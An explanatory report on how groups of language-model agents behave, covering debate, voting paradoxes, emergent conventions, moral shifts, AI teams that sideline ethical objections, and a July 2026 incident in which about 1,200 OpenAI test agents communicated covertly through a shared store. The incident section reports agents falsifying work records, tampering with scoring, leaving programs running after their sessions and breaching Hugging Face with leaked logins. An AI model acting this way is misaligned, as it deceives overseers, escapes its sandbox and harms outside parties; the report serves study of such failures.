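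Lower susceptibility to influence also didn't guarantee recovery. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds with human participants, later choices matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones. The models' choices didn't consistently move toward or away from that ranking, and under strong influence their average change was close to zero.

The comparison with people is only approximate. People listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. The divergence measure may also exaggerate the gap, because it rises steeply when a song with almost no independent support becomes popular. The models' independent choices were much more concentrated than people's, so more songs had almost no independent support. There was also no correct answer, so the study shows how far agents follow one another, but not how often this leads them to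 a wrong answer.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also go wrong when its members talk freely but leave out the most important facts. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task to study this. Every member gets shared facts that favour a wrong option, plus some facts that nobody else has. The right option becomes clear only when the members combine their unshared facts.

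Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it. Each agent has one further fact:

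- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two count against the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. None of the four facts is very informative alone, so an agent may not realise that its fact is worth mentioning.

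Shared facts are also more likely to come up because more agents can mention them. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact known to one comes up only 30% of the time. All four private facts would come up together less than 1% of the time. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more of their discussions on shared facts than on private ones.

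Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with only their own share. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67%. How well a model solved the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its groups did.

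Discussion usually improved on the members' first answers, which were right at most 22% of the time, so the groups failed mostly by using too little of what they knew. People have the same difficulty. On the three tasks the researchers wrote, discussion raised people's accuracy from 13% to 39%, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% for agents that had all the facts.

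Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy on those three tasks to only 47%. To find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or to use them, Li and colleagues then forced every agent to disclose all its facts in the first round. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 4% to 93% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them.

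Forced disclosure is impractical if agents know too much to list. The researchers also tried a short procedure in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 80% with three models. Gains would probably be smaller on typical tasks, because these 18 tasks were unusually hard for groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17% on them without help, but 55% on the whole benchmark.

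Telling one agent to dissent helped some groups and harmed others. On the three hand-written tasks, it raised accuracy from 23% to 49% in groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose groups already shared information well, one dissenter lowered accuracy from 89% to 31%.

### Multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, developers have several agents, often copies of the same model, answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and revise their own. After a fixed number of rounds, the group usually takes a majority vote. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues reported that this improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, likewise finds that teams often outperform single agents. Researchers mainly credit the agents' different perspectives and the feedback they give each other,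 although Tillmann notes that both are hard to measure.

Agents in a debate can also persuade a peer to give up a correct answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent read the opinions of five peers before answering. The researchers secretly told some peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. When all five argued for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Accuracy also fell further when the opposing peers were more capable or made longer arguments.

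The design resembles Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people agreed with a group's obviously wrong judgment. But following a majority is often sensible. On a question with ten options, honest and independent peers would seldom choose the same wrong one, so three matching answers are normally strong evidence. The agents wrongly treated coordinated answers as independent, though their instructions included no warning about this. Most of the models tested were also small or dated, but a reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

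Peers can do harm without being hostile. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andrea Wynn and colleagues in which debate lowered accuracy because agents abandoned correct answers. They also cite an experiment by Jiaming Qu and colleagues, who found that wrong peers caused more harmful changes than correct peers caused helpful ones. Making an agent more stubborn helps only partly, because a stubborn agent will usually resist correction too.

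### Debate or vote?

Since debate normally ends in a vote, the vote alone might explain its success. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by comparing debates among five agents with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks, which included arithmetic, medical questions and formal logic:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
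| **One agent** | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| **Two rounds of debate, then a vote** | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| **Five rounds of debate, then a vote** | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| **Vote without debate** | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On 100 arithmetic questions, a single Qwen agent scored 81%, a vote among agents scored 99%, and two rounds of debate scored 76%, so the debating group did worse than one of its members would have done alone. These questions account for the whole difference between voting and debate for Qwen, since the two methods were about equal on average across the other six benchmarks. Smaller tests with a larger Qwen model and with GPT-4 also found little difference between them.

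Choi and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies favoured debate because of how they extracted the agents' final answers. With an older extraction program, debate beat voting by 75% to 67% on a set of school mathematics problems. When the agents had to state their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

They also offer a theoretical explanation that models an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After reading the group's answers, including its own, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

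Suppose that five identical agents each start with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.7. If four of the five answers are right, every urn then holds 11 right balls out of 15, and the probability rises to 0.73. If only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 0.6. On average 3.5 answers are right, which gives

(7 + 3.5) / 15 = 0.7

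The expected probability hasn't changed, and it doesn't change in any later round either. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Any one debate may move the agents toward the truth or away from it, but on average debate does neither.

A vote, by contrast, improves on the individual agents. The majority answer among the five agents' first answers is right 83.7% of the time. If the agents vote after one round of debate instead, accuracy falls slightly to 82.6%. Each agent is still as accurate on average as before, but the same answers have now influenced all of them, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

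The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all hear one another, but may not hold if each hears only some of the others. The urn model also makes a stronger assumption, that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it. An agent in the model never finds a mistake in a partner's reasoning. The theorem therefore shows that debate adds nothing if agents only count answers, but it doesn't rule out gains from checking each other's arguments.

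Real agents also did worse than the martingale model predicts. Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% after the first round to 40% after the fifth, although Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as roughly flat from round to round. In arithmetic, the first exchange seems to have done considerable harm, since Qwen scored 81% alone but only 54% after the first round.

### When debate does help

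Debate should improve accuracy if correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. If each right answer in the urn example added 1.5 balls and each wrong answer still added one, the expected probability of a correct answer would rise from 0.70 to about 0.73 in the first round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that state their confidence, provided that they are more confident when they are right. Language models are often overconfident, so this condition may fail. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains agents to criticise answers, and shows that accuracy tends to rise during debate if their criticism tends to favour the truth.

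*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. The two theorems are compatible because they describe agents that learn from their peers in different ways.

To estimate how much a group could gain by keeping every correct answer, Choi and colleagues kept an agent's answer unchanged for the rest of the debate once it was right. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 83%, but a real system couldn't do it without already knowing the answers. Two practical versions, in which agents tended to keep or adopt the majority's answer, did better than ordinary debate but still scored slightly below a vote without debate.

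Whether debate helps also depends on the model and the starting answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that, under the same procedure, debate improved little on voting for Qwen2.5 3B but produced a lasting gain for Qwen3 4B. Debate helped more when the agents' first proposals included the correct answer more often. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* recommends starting with diverse answers so that at least one is more likely to be right.

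When each agent holds different facts, though, a vote on their first answers can be useless. In HiddenBench, those answers were usually wrong, so the jury theorem implies that adding voters would make the majority less likely to be right. Agents in that position have to communicate, and they did far better when they exchanged facts before defending a conclusion.

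## Can a group adopt a goal that none of its members would choose?

A group that votes on what to do can commit itself to something that every member opposes, even if all the members are honest and the group follows an ordinary majority rule.

Suppose three agents run a company's website and have to decide whether to launch a new version. Their instructions allow a launch only if the new version is finished, secure and affordable. Each agent thinks one condition fails, but each has a different one in mind.

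| | Finished? | Secure? | Affordable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Agent B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Agent C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on each condition separately, every condition passes by two votes to one and the group launches the site, even though all three would vote against the launch itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same problem in courts, where judges who vote on each legal issue can reach a different verdict from judges who vote directly on the outcome.

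Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. With ten agents and ten conditions, every condition could pass nine to one even though all ten agents oppose the project, because each agent rejects a different condition. Larger groups don't remove it either. If 75% of a large group accepts each of three conditions, and the agents' views on the three are unrelated, only about 42% accept all three.

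The group may be right to launch. Suppose each condition was equally likely to hold or fail beforehand, and each agent judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A condition that two of the three agents accept is then 90% likely to hold, so all three conditions hold with probability 0.9³, or 73%. The launch is probably justified, and the agents would agree if they took one another's judgments into account. If each agent is right only 70% of the time, the probability falls to 34%, and the group should not launch.

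An orchestrator could accidentally create this dilemma by sending out each condition as a separate question and combining the answers, because no agent would then consider the launch as a whole.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can avoid such conflicts while meeting a few modest conditions. They considered a group whose members judge two unrelated claims, P and Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and the negation of each. They asked for a rule with these properties:

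- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of consistent judgments that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it treats all members alike, so the result stays the same if two members exchange their judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each claim or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

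To see why these conditions clash, suppose that agent A accepts both P and Q, agent B accepts only P, and agent C accepts only Q. Two agents then accept P, two accept Q, and two (B and C) accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity makes only the number of supporters matter, so systematicity requires the same result for all three claims. The group must therefore accept all three, which cannot all be true, or reject all three. Rejecting them would require accepting "not P", "not Q" and "both P and Q", which is also a contradiction. Universal domain prevents the designer from excluding this combination of judgments.

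The argument also works for larger groups. A designer can add agents in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, and each pair gives all three claims one more supporter. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept P and half reject it, so the group must accept either both P and "not P" or neither. The proof doesn't depend on a simple majority, so a two-thirds rule fails too. A designer has to give up at least one condition, for example by letting one agent decide.

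### The order of the votes

A group may also vote on its goals directly, by comparing them two at a time. Suppose that three agents maintain a program and rank four possible goals for the coming week:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Fix bugs | Add features | Write a full manual | Write half a manual |
| **Agent B** | Add features | Write a full manual | Write half a manual | Fix bugs |
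| **Agent C** | Write a full manual | Write half a manual | Fix bugs | Add features |

Among the three goals other than the half manual, one majority prefers bugs to features, another prefers features to the full manual, and a third prefers the full manual to bugs. This is called a Condorcet cycle. The group has no consistent ranking even though each agent does, and whichever of the three goals enters the voting last will win.

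With all four goals, the result can be worse. Suppose the agents first vote between features and the full manual, then between the winner and bugs, and finally between that winner and the half manual. Features win the first vote, bugs the second and the half manual the third. The group adopts the half manual, although all three agents would rather write the full one.

This result assumes that the agents don't look ahead. If they did, agent A would realise that bugs would lose the last vote, so it would support features in the second. Features would then beat the half manual. Cycles are also fairly rare in small groups. If three agents rank three options at random, a cycle appears about 6% of the time, and agents with identical rankings can't produce one. But when a cycle exists, the agent that sets the order of the votes can choose the group's goal.

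### The trip to Abilene

A group can also adopt a goal that none of its members wants without anyone disagreeing. In 1974 the management scholar Jerry Harvey called this the Abilene paradox, after a trip his family took in Texas. On a hot afternoon, his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea, and Harvey and his mother-in-law agreed. The trip was miserable, and afterward they found out that none of them had wanted to go. His father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

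The family's behaviour makes sense if each person wanted to please the others. Suppose each member of a group would lose one point by going along with a plan, but two points by blocking a plan that the others want. A member should agree if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the others want the plan. The proposal may raise that estimate above 50%, and each member who agrees gives the next member more evidence that the plan is popular. The process resembles a cascade, except that the members are wrong about one another's wishes rather than about an outside fact.

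The mistake disappears once the members learn what the others want. In the website example, by contrast, the vote on the conditions would still approve the launch even if the agents knew everything about one another's views.

Language-model agents may be vulnerable to the Abilene paradox because they tend to be agreeable. Hashemi and colleagues cite research showing that models often agree with a user's stated position even when this makes their answers less accurate. But this doesn't show that agents in a group would misjudge one another's wishes, as people in the paradox do.

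### A leaning that no agent shows at first

In the cases so far, the group acted against its members' views without changing them. Interaction can also change what the members choose, as researchers have shown with an exercise called the naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each pick a letter from a list. They gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a group.

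Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents and a list of ten letters, using three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, a single letter became the convention for the whole group, though the agents met only in pairs and nobody had asked the group to agree.

Each model's groups favoured particular letters, although all ten were equally good. Some of these preferences came from the individual agents. For instance, when the list contained the whole alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 agents favoured some of the ten letters even though the individual agents showed no significant preference on their first choice.

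A version with only two letters, M and Q, shows where such a leaning can come from. The agents picked both letters about equally often in their first two games. From the third game on, their choices depended on their history, but not in the same way for both letters. For example, after failing to match their partner twice, agents with one history picked M 85% of the time, while agents with the same history but with M and Q swapped picked Q only 45% of the time and M 55%. If equally many agents had each history, M would get about 70% of their choices. Agents then met M more often in successful games, which strengthened its lead.

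Each agent therefore had the leaning from the beginning, but it appeared only after certain experiences with other agents. A test of a fresh agent's first choice would miss it.

### Amplified, created and reversed

The same three researchers and a fourth then studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They worked out how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups, after checking that the results closely matched games with the models themselves. This let them run each game 1,000 times with 24 agents and simulate much larger groups.

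They used eleven pairs of words associated with social bias. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents showed three different patterns:

- With "American" and "Mexican", single agents leaned toward "Mexican", and the groups settled on it even more often.
- With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but the groups favoured "African".
- With "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned toward "straight", but the groups favoured "gay".

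The last pattern comes closest to a group choosing what its members would not. With this model, it appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with two or three agents would have missed it. Models also differed in which way their groups leaned. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

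Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can establish either word, but in a large group chance fluctuations mostly cancel out and a consistent leaning remains. If every agent chose one word 52% of the time, the other word would still lead about a third of the time among 24 agents, but almost never among 10,000. In the simulations, sufficiently large groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. Two agents were enough for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", while a Qwen model choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

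### From words to opinions

The letters in a naming game are interchangeable, and agents earn points for matching. With most goals, a team may have instructions, values or evidence in favour of one option, and may gain nothing by agreeing on another. In the version of the group-size study published in August 2026, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's choice, which they say does not correspond directly to a departure from human values. When they had agents briefly justify their choices, groups still developed leanings that were stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur under those conditions.

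The lesson for goals is mainly a warning about testing. An agent may respond differently after a series of encounters than it did at first, and a large group may behave differently from a small one. Experiments with more meaningful choices come closer to showing whether this can also affect what agents try to achieve.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "globalism" and "nationalism". At each step, one agent in a group, typically of 50, saw a list of the opinions that all the others supported, and then chose which to support itself. It had no memory and did not see its own earlier choice. For almost every combination of nine models and 100 pairs, one formula described the probability of choosing the first opinion:

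P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures how closely agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their leaning toward the first opinion. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when the second is ahead by *h*.

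Suppose that β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, so the agents lean slightly toward the first opinion:

| Share of the group that supports the first opinion | Chance that the next agent chooses it | Effect on its support |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | Rises |
| 45% | 50% | Rises |
| 40% | 40% | Stays about the same |
| 30% | 23% | Falls |
| 3.5% | 3.5% | Stays about the same |

A group that starts evenly divided will usually move toward the opinion its members favour. But if support starts well below 40%, it tends to fall further, until nearly everyone supports the other opinion. Chance could eventually bring the group back, but this may take a very long time. The group can get stuck this way only if β is greater than 1 and *h* is below √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β, which is about 0.27 when β is 2. If members lean more strongly than that, the group recovers from any starting point.

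Real groups behaved much as the formula predicts. Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved toward "gender self-identification". When 70% started with "biological sex classification", some groups moved toward it and others away from it. When 90% did, virtually all the groups stayed with it. But groups of the same model always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however they started. The researchers estimate that the trap exists for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

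The researchers chose the lopsided starting point in these runs, so the experiment mainly shows that a group can stay in a state its members don't favour, not that it would get there unaided. Temporarily adding agents with fixed opinions can also push a group into such a state, and the group may stay there after those agents leave. The agents in the experiment also had no arguments to weigh and no use for their answer. The list of other agents' opinions was almost the only information they received, so following the majority may have been a reasonable guess about what the task required.

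Studies also disagree about whether better models will be easier to trap. De Marzo and colleagues expect so, because more capable models follow majorities more closely. But Hashemi and colleagues found that when agents recommended songs, the more capable models relied more on their own judgment. The tasks may explain the difference, since the song agents had lyrics to judge. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that an earlier result by De Marzo and two other researchers, on the largest group that can reach consensus, reflects how well a model can detect a slight majority in a long list. If so, a stronger model may follow the majority more closely partly because it counts better.

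### Moral judgments

Discussion can also change what agents consider acceptable. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model first worked alone and rated the act from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, instructed to work toward a shared judgment, and afterwards each copy reflected privately.

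When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, all six models rated the harmful act as more acceptable after discussing it in groups than when judging it alone. For GPT-4.1, the change was significant only in groups of three. Across the models, group discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, an agent that gave a rating of 5 or more in 30% of cases when alone would do so in about 44% of cases after group discussion. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several.

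Human groups show a similar shift. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the shift in humans to greater attention to consequences, while the models' reasons seemed to differ between models. The evidence on the models' reasons is harder to interpret than the shift itself. For example, groups showed more impartial concern for everyone across all the models combined, but no single model showed a significant increase. The study also doesn't separate the effect of hearing other agents from the effect of considering the dilemma for longer.

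After the website vote, all three agents still opposed the launch, but here the agents themselves came to find the act more acceptable. An inspector could therefore detect the change by questioning them after the discussion, but not by testing the model on its own.

### Organisations of agents

The most direct evidence on goals comes from a study by researchers mostly from Anthropic. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which profit or efficiency conflicted with ethics. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of agents with different roles exchanged e-mails and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these scenarios on conduct that US regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a team wrote software, either to recommend news articles,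 where misinformation attracted more views, or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goal than a single agent but worse on ethics. A language model scored the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and people rated a sample of 74 as a check. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38. Refusals counted as perfectly ethical, and single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the language model's scores.

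Shen and colleagues looked for the causes in the teams' records. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered the ethics of the whole proposal. An agent working alone had to think about everything and always raised the ethical issues. Some agents in broader roles objected, but the others ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents willing to continue. In one software team, an agent proposed a way of recommending as much misinformation as possible. A second agent approved the proposal, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

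In these failures, as in the website vote, nobody judged the whole plan. But here the members did not vote, and some lost their influence because they objected.

The gap depended strongly on the model. This table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than those of single agents, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | 0.48 | 0.05 |
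| **Sepsis treatment** | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **News recommendations** | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. In the news task, it made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no general gap, but this isn't entirely reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending e-mails in the right format. The study therefore shows that good behaviour by single agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour by teams, but not that teams are generally worse.

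Also, the teams' goals came from the client's request or the software specification. The teams differed from single agents in how much they would sacrifice to achieve those goals. None of these experiments let a group choose and pursue its own project, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Does the group itself have a goal?

If the three website agents launch a site that none of them wants to launch, it is unclear whose goal the launch is. In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that statements about what a group believes or decides are metaphors that indirectly describe its members. In this case, saying that the group wants to launch the site can't mean that its members want to.

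In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as anything that forms a picture of its surroundings, has goals, and acts on that picture to achieve them. A suitably organised company or court can do this. Its members' attitudes and actions still determine everything it does, so List and Pettit don't believe it has a mind separate from theirs. But their theorem implies that a group can't always base its view on each question on what its members think about that question if its views are to be consistent. To predict the group's decisions, an observer also has to know its procedures and past decisions.

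A sceptic can accept all this and still say that there are only three agents, their votes and a rule for combining them. Whether calling the group an agent explains anything more depends on what the group does next. If the website agents launch the site and disband, saying that the group "wanted" to launch it adds nothing to the record of the votes. If they keep promoting the site, find ways around obstacles and continue after one of them has been replaced, ascribing a goal to the group helps to predict what they will do. Hammond and colleagues used the same test when they ascribed a goal to a termite colony.

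By this test, the groups in the naming game hardly have goals, because they keep to a convention but do nothing as a group to bring it about. De Marzo and colleagues' groups tend to return to their majority opinion after small disturbances, but they don't choose between ways of doing so. The consultancies come much closer to having goals, because they revised their proposals to serve the client's aim and carried on without the members that objected. But the individual agents also had instructions to pursue that aim, so an observer needs the idea of a group goal mainly to explain why the team gave ethics less weight than a single agent did.

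The source of the goal also affects how someone could correct the group. If the goal comes only from how the group combines its votes, retraining the members to oppose it won't help, because they already do. If discussion has changed what the members themselves want, a new voting rule may return the same result.

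## How did about 1,200 isolated agents come to work on a project nobody had assigned?

In July 2026, about 1,200 language-model agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to communicate, divided up work and began projects that nobody had assigned. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is much messier than a naming game or a staged vote, but the agents chose their own projects.

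The closest study of the agents' messages and reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave its own account on the same day, in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

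### Impossible tasks and a shared store

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each agent got a piece of software and a description of one flaw in it, and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions said that any other route would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

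OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. All the agents could install software from one shared store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of what other agents had fetched.

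Agents had used the store to communicate before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have it, so it left a note in the store asking for the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and it believes that agents without permission to communicate did so because they generalised from this training.

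On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. In early July, the agents' traffic put the store out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for the incident did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

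### One request for help

The main board of the July incident began late on 8 July. One agent had discovered that it could create folders in the store, and seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible. It knew other agents used the same store, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. The board's founder didn't realise that it had started the exchange and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Some had already been using another board in the store for about five hours, but that board attracted far fewer agents. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

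About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a dossier of findings so it could take over the research. The newcomer decided there were "too many duplicate efforts" and became the board's main coordinator, sending other agents hundreds of assignments.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator. It was therefore influential but not in full control. Agents had begun many of the projects before it arrived, and some advertised their remaining budget and offered to help, like bidders in Smith's Contract Net.

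### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents that shared files and machines soon interfered with one another's work, so they developed rules to prevent this. The "owner" of something was the only agent allowed to change it. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait. An agent planning a risky step could announce it and give others time to "VETO" it.

In one case, only agent B was allowed to write a certain file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule. It checked how long a teammate had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over. Tambe had designed STEAM to reassign a silent teammate's role, but these agents worked out a similar procedure themselves.

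The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied. Another found that someone had overwritten shared code despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

Other conventions developed as the board grew. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently. It asked its peers to write to its mailbox, and they did. Other agents created their own, and at least one explicitly copied the idea after looking at a peer's mailbox.

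On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from the agent that had first claimed a name, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

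### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score, but they thought the scorer would also check how they got it.

The agents concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They had good reason to think so, because their instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, and some agents had found the benchmark's paper and code online, which described such a check. But OpenAI was using its own version of the scorer, which lacked this check.

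This mistake gave the group its main project. Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them even if they later staged a legitimate-looking solution. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. After the founder told the coordinator that the scorer was strict, the coordinator directed agents to look for ways to make a flag seem honestly earned and to hide that an agent had already seen it. The agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack, falsify the records of their work and interfere with the scoring.

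The agents were better at correcting some other mistakes. They wanted to know why their virtual computers occasionally restarted, and one theory was that a shortage of memory caused it. Agents abandoned this theory after others reported restarts when plenty of memory was free. When an agent wrongly predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, its peers soon pointed out the error.

The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others how it had done. Some agents left programs behind to report on the scorer after their runs ended. A few of these worked, but the most informative result that Wijk and colleagues traced showed only the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agents repeated the belief to one another, but this added no evidence for it.

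### The turn to Hugging Face

On 9 July, the founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of another model's attempts at similar tasks. It asked on the board whether anyone had login details for the site. The next day, another agent found and shared some that people had left exposed online. The agents then used these logins and previously unknown security flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

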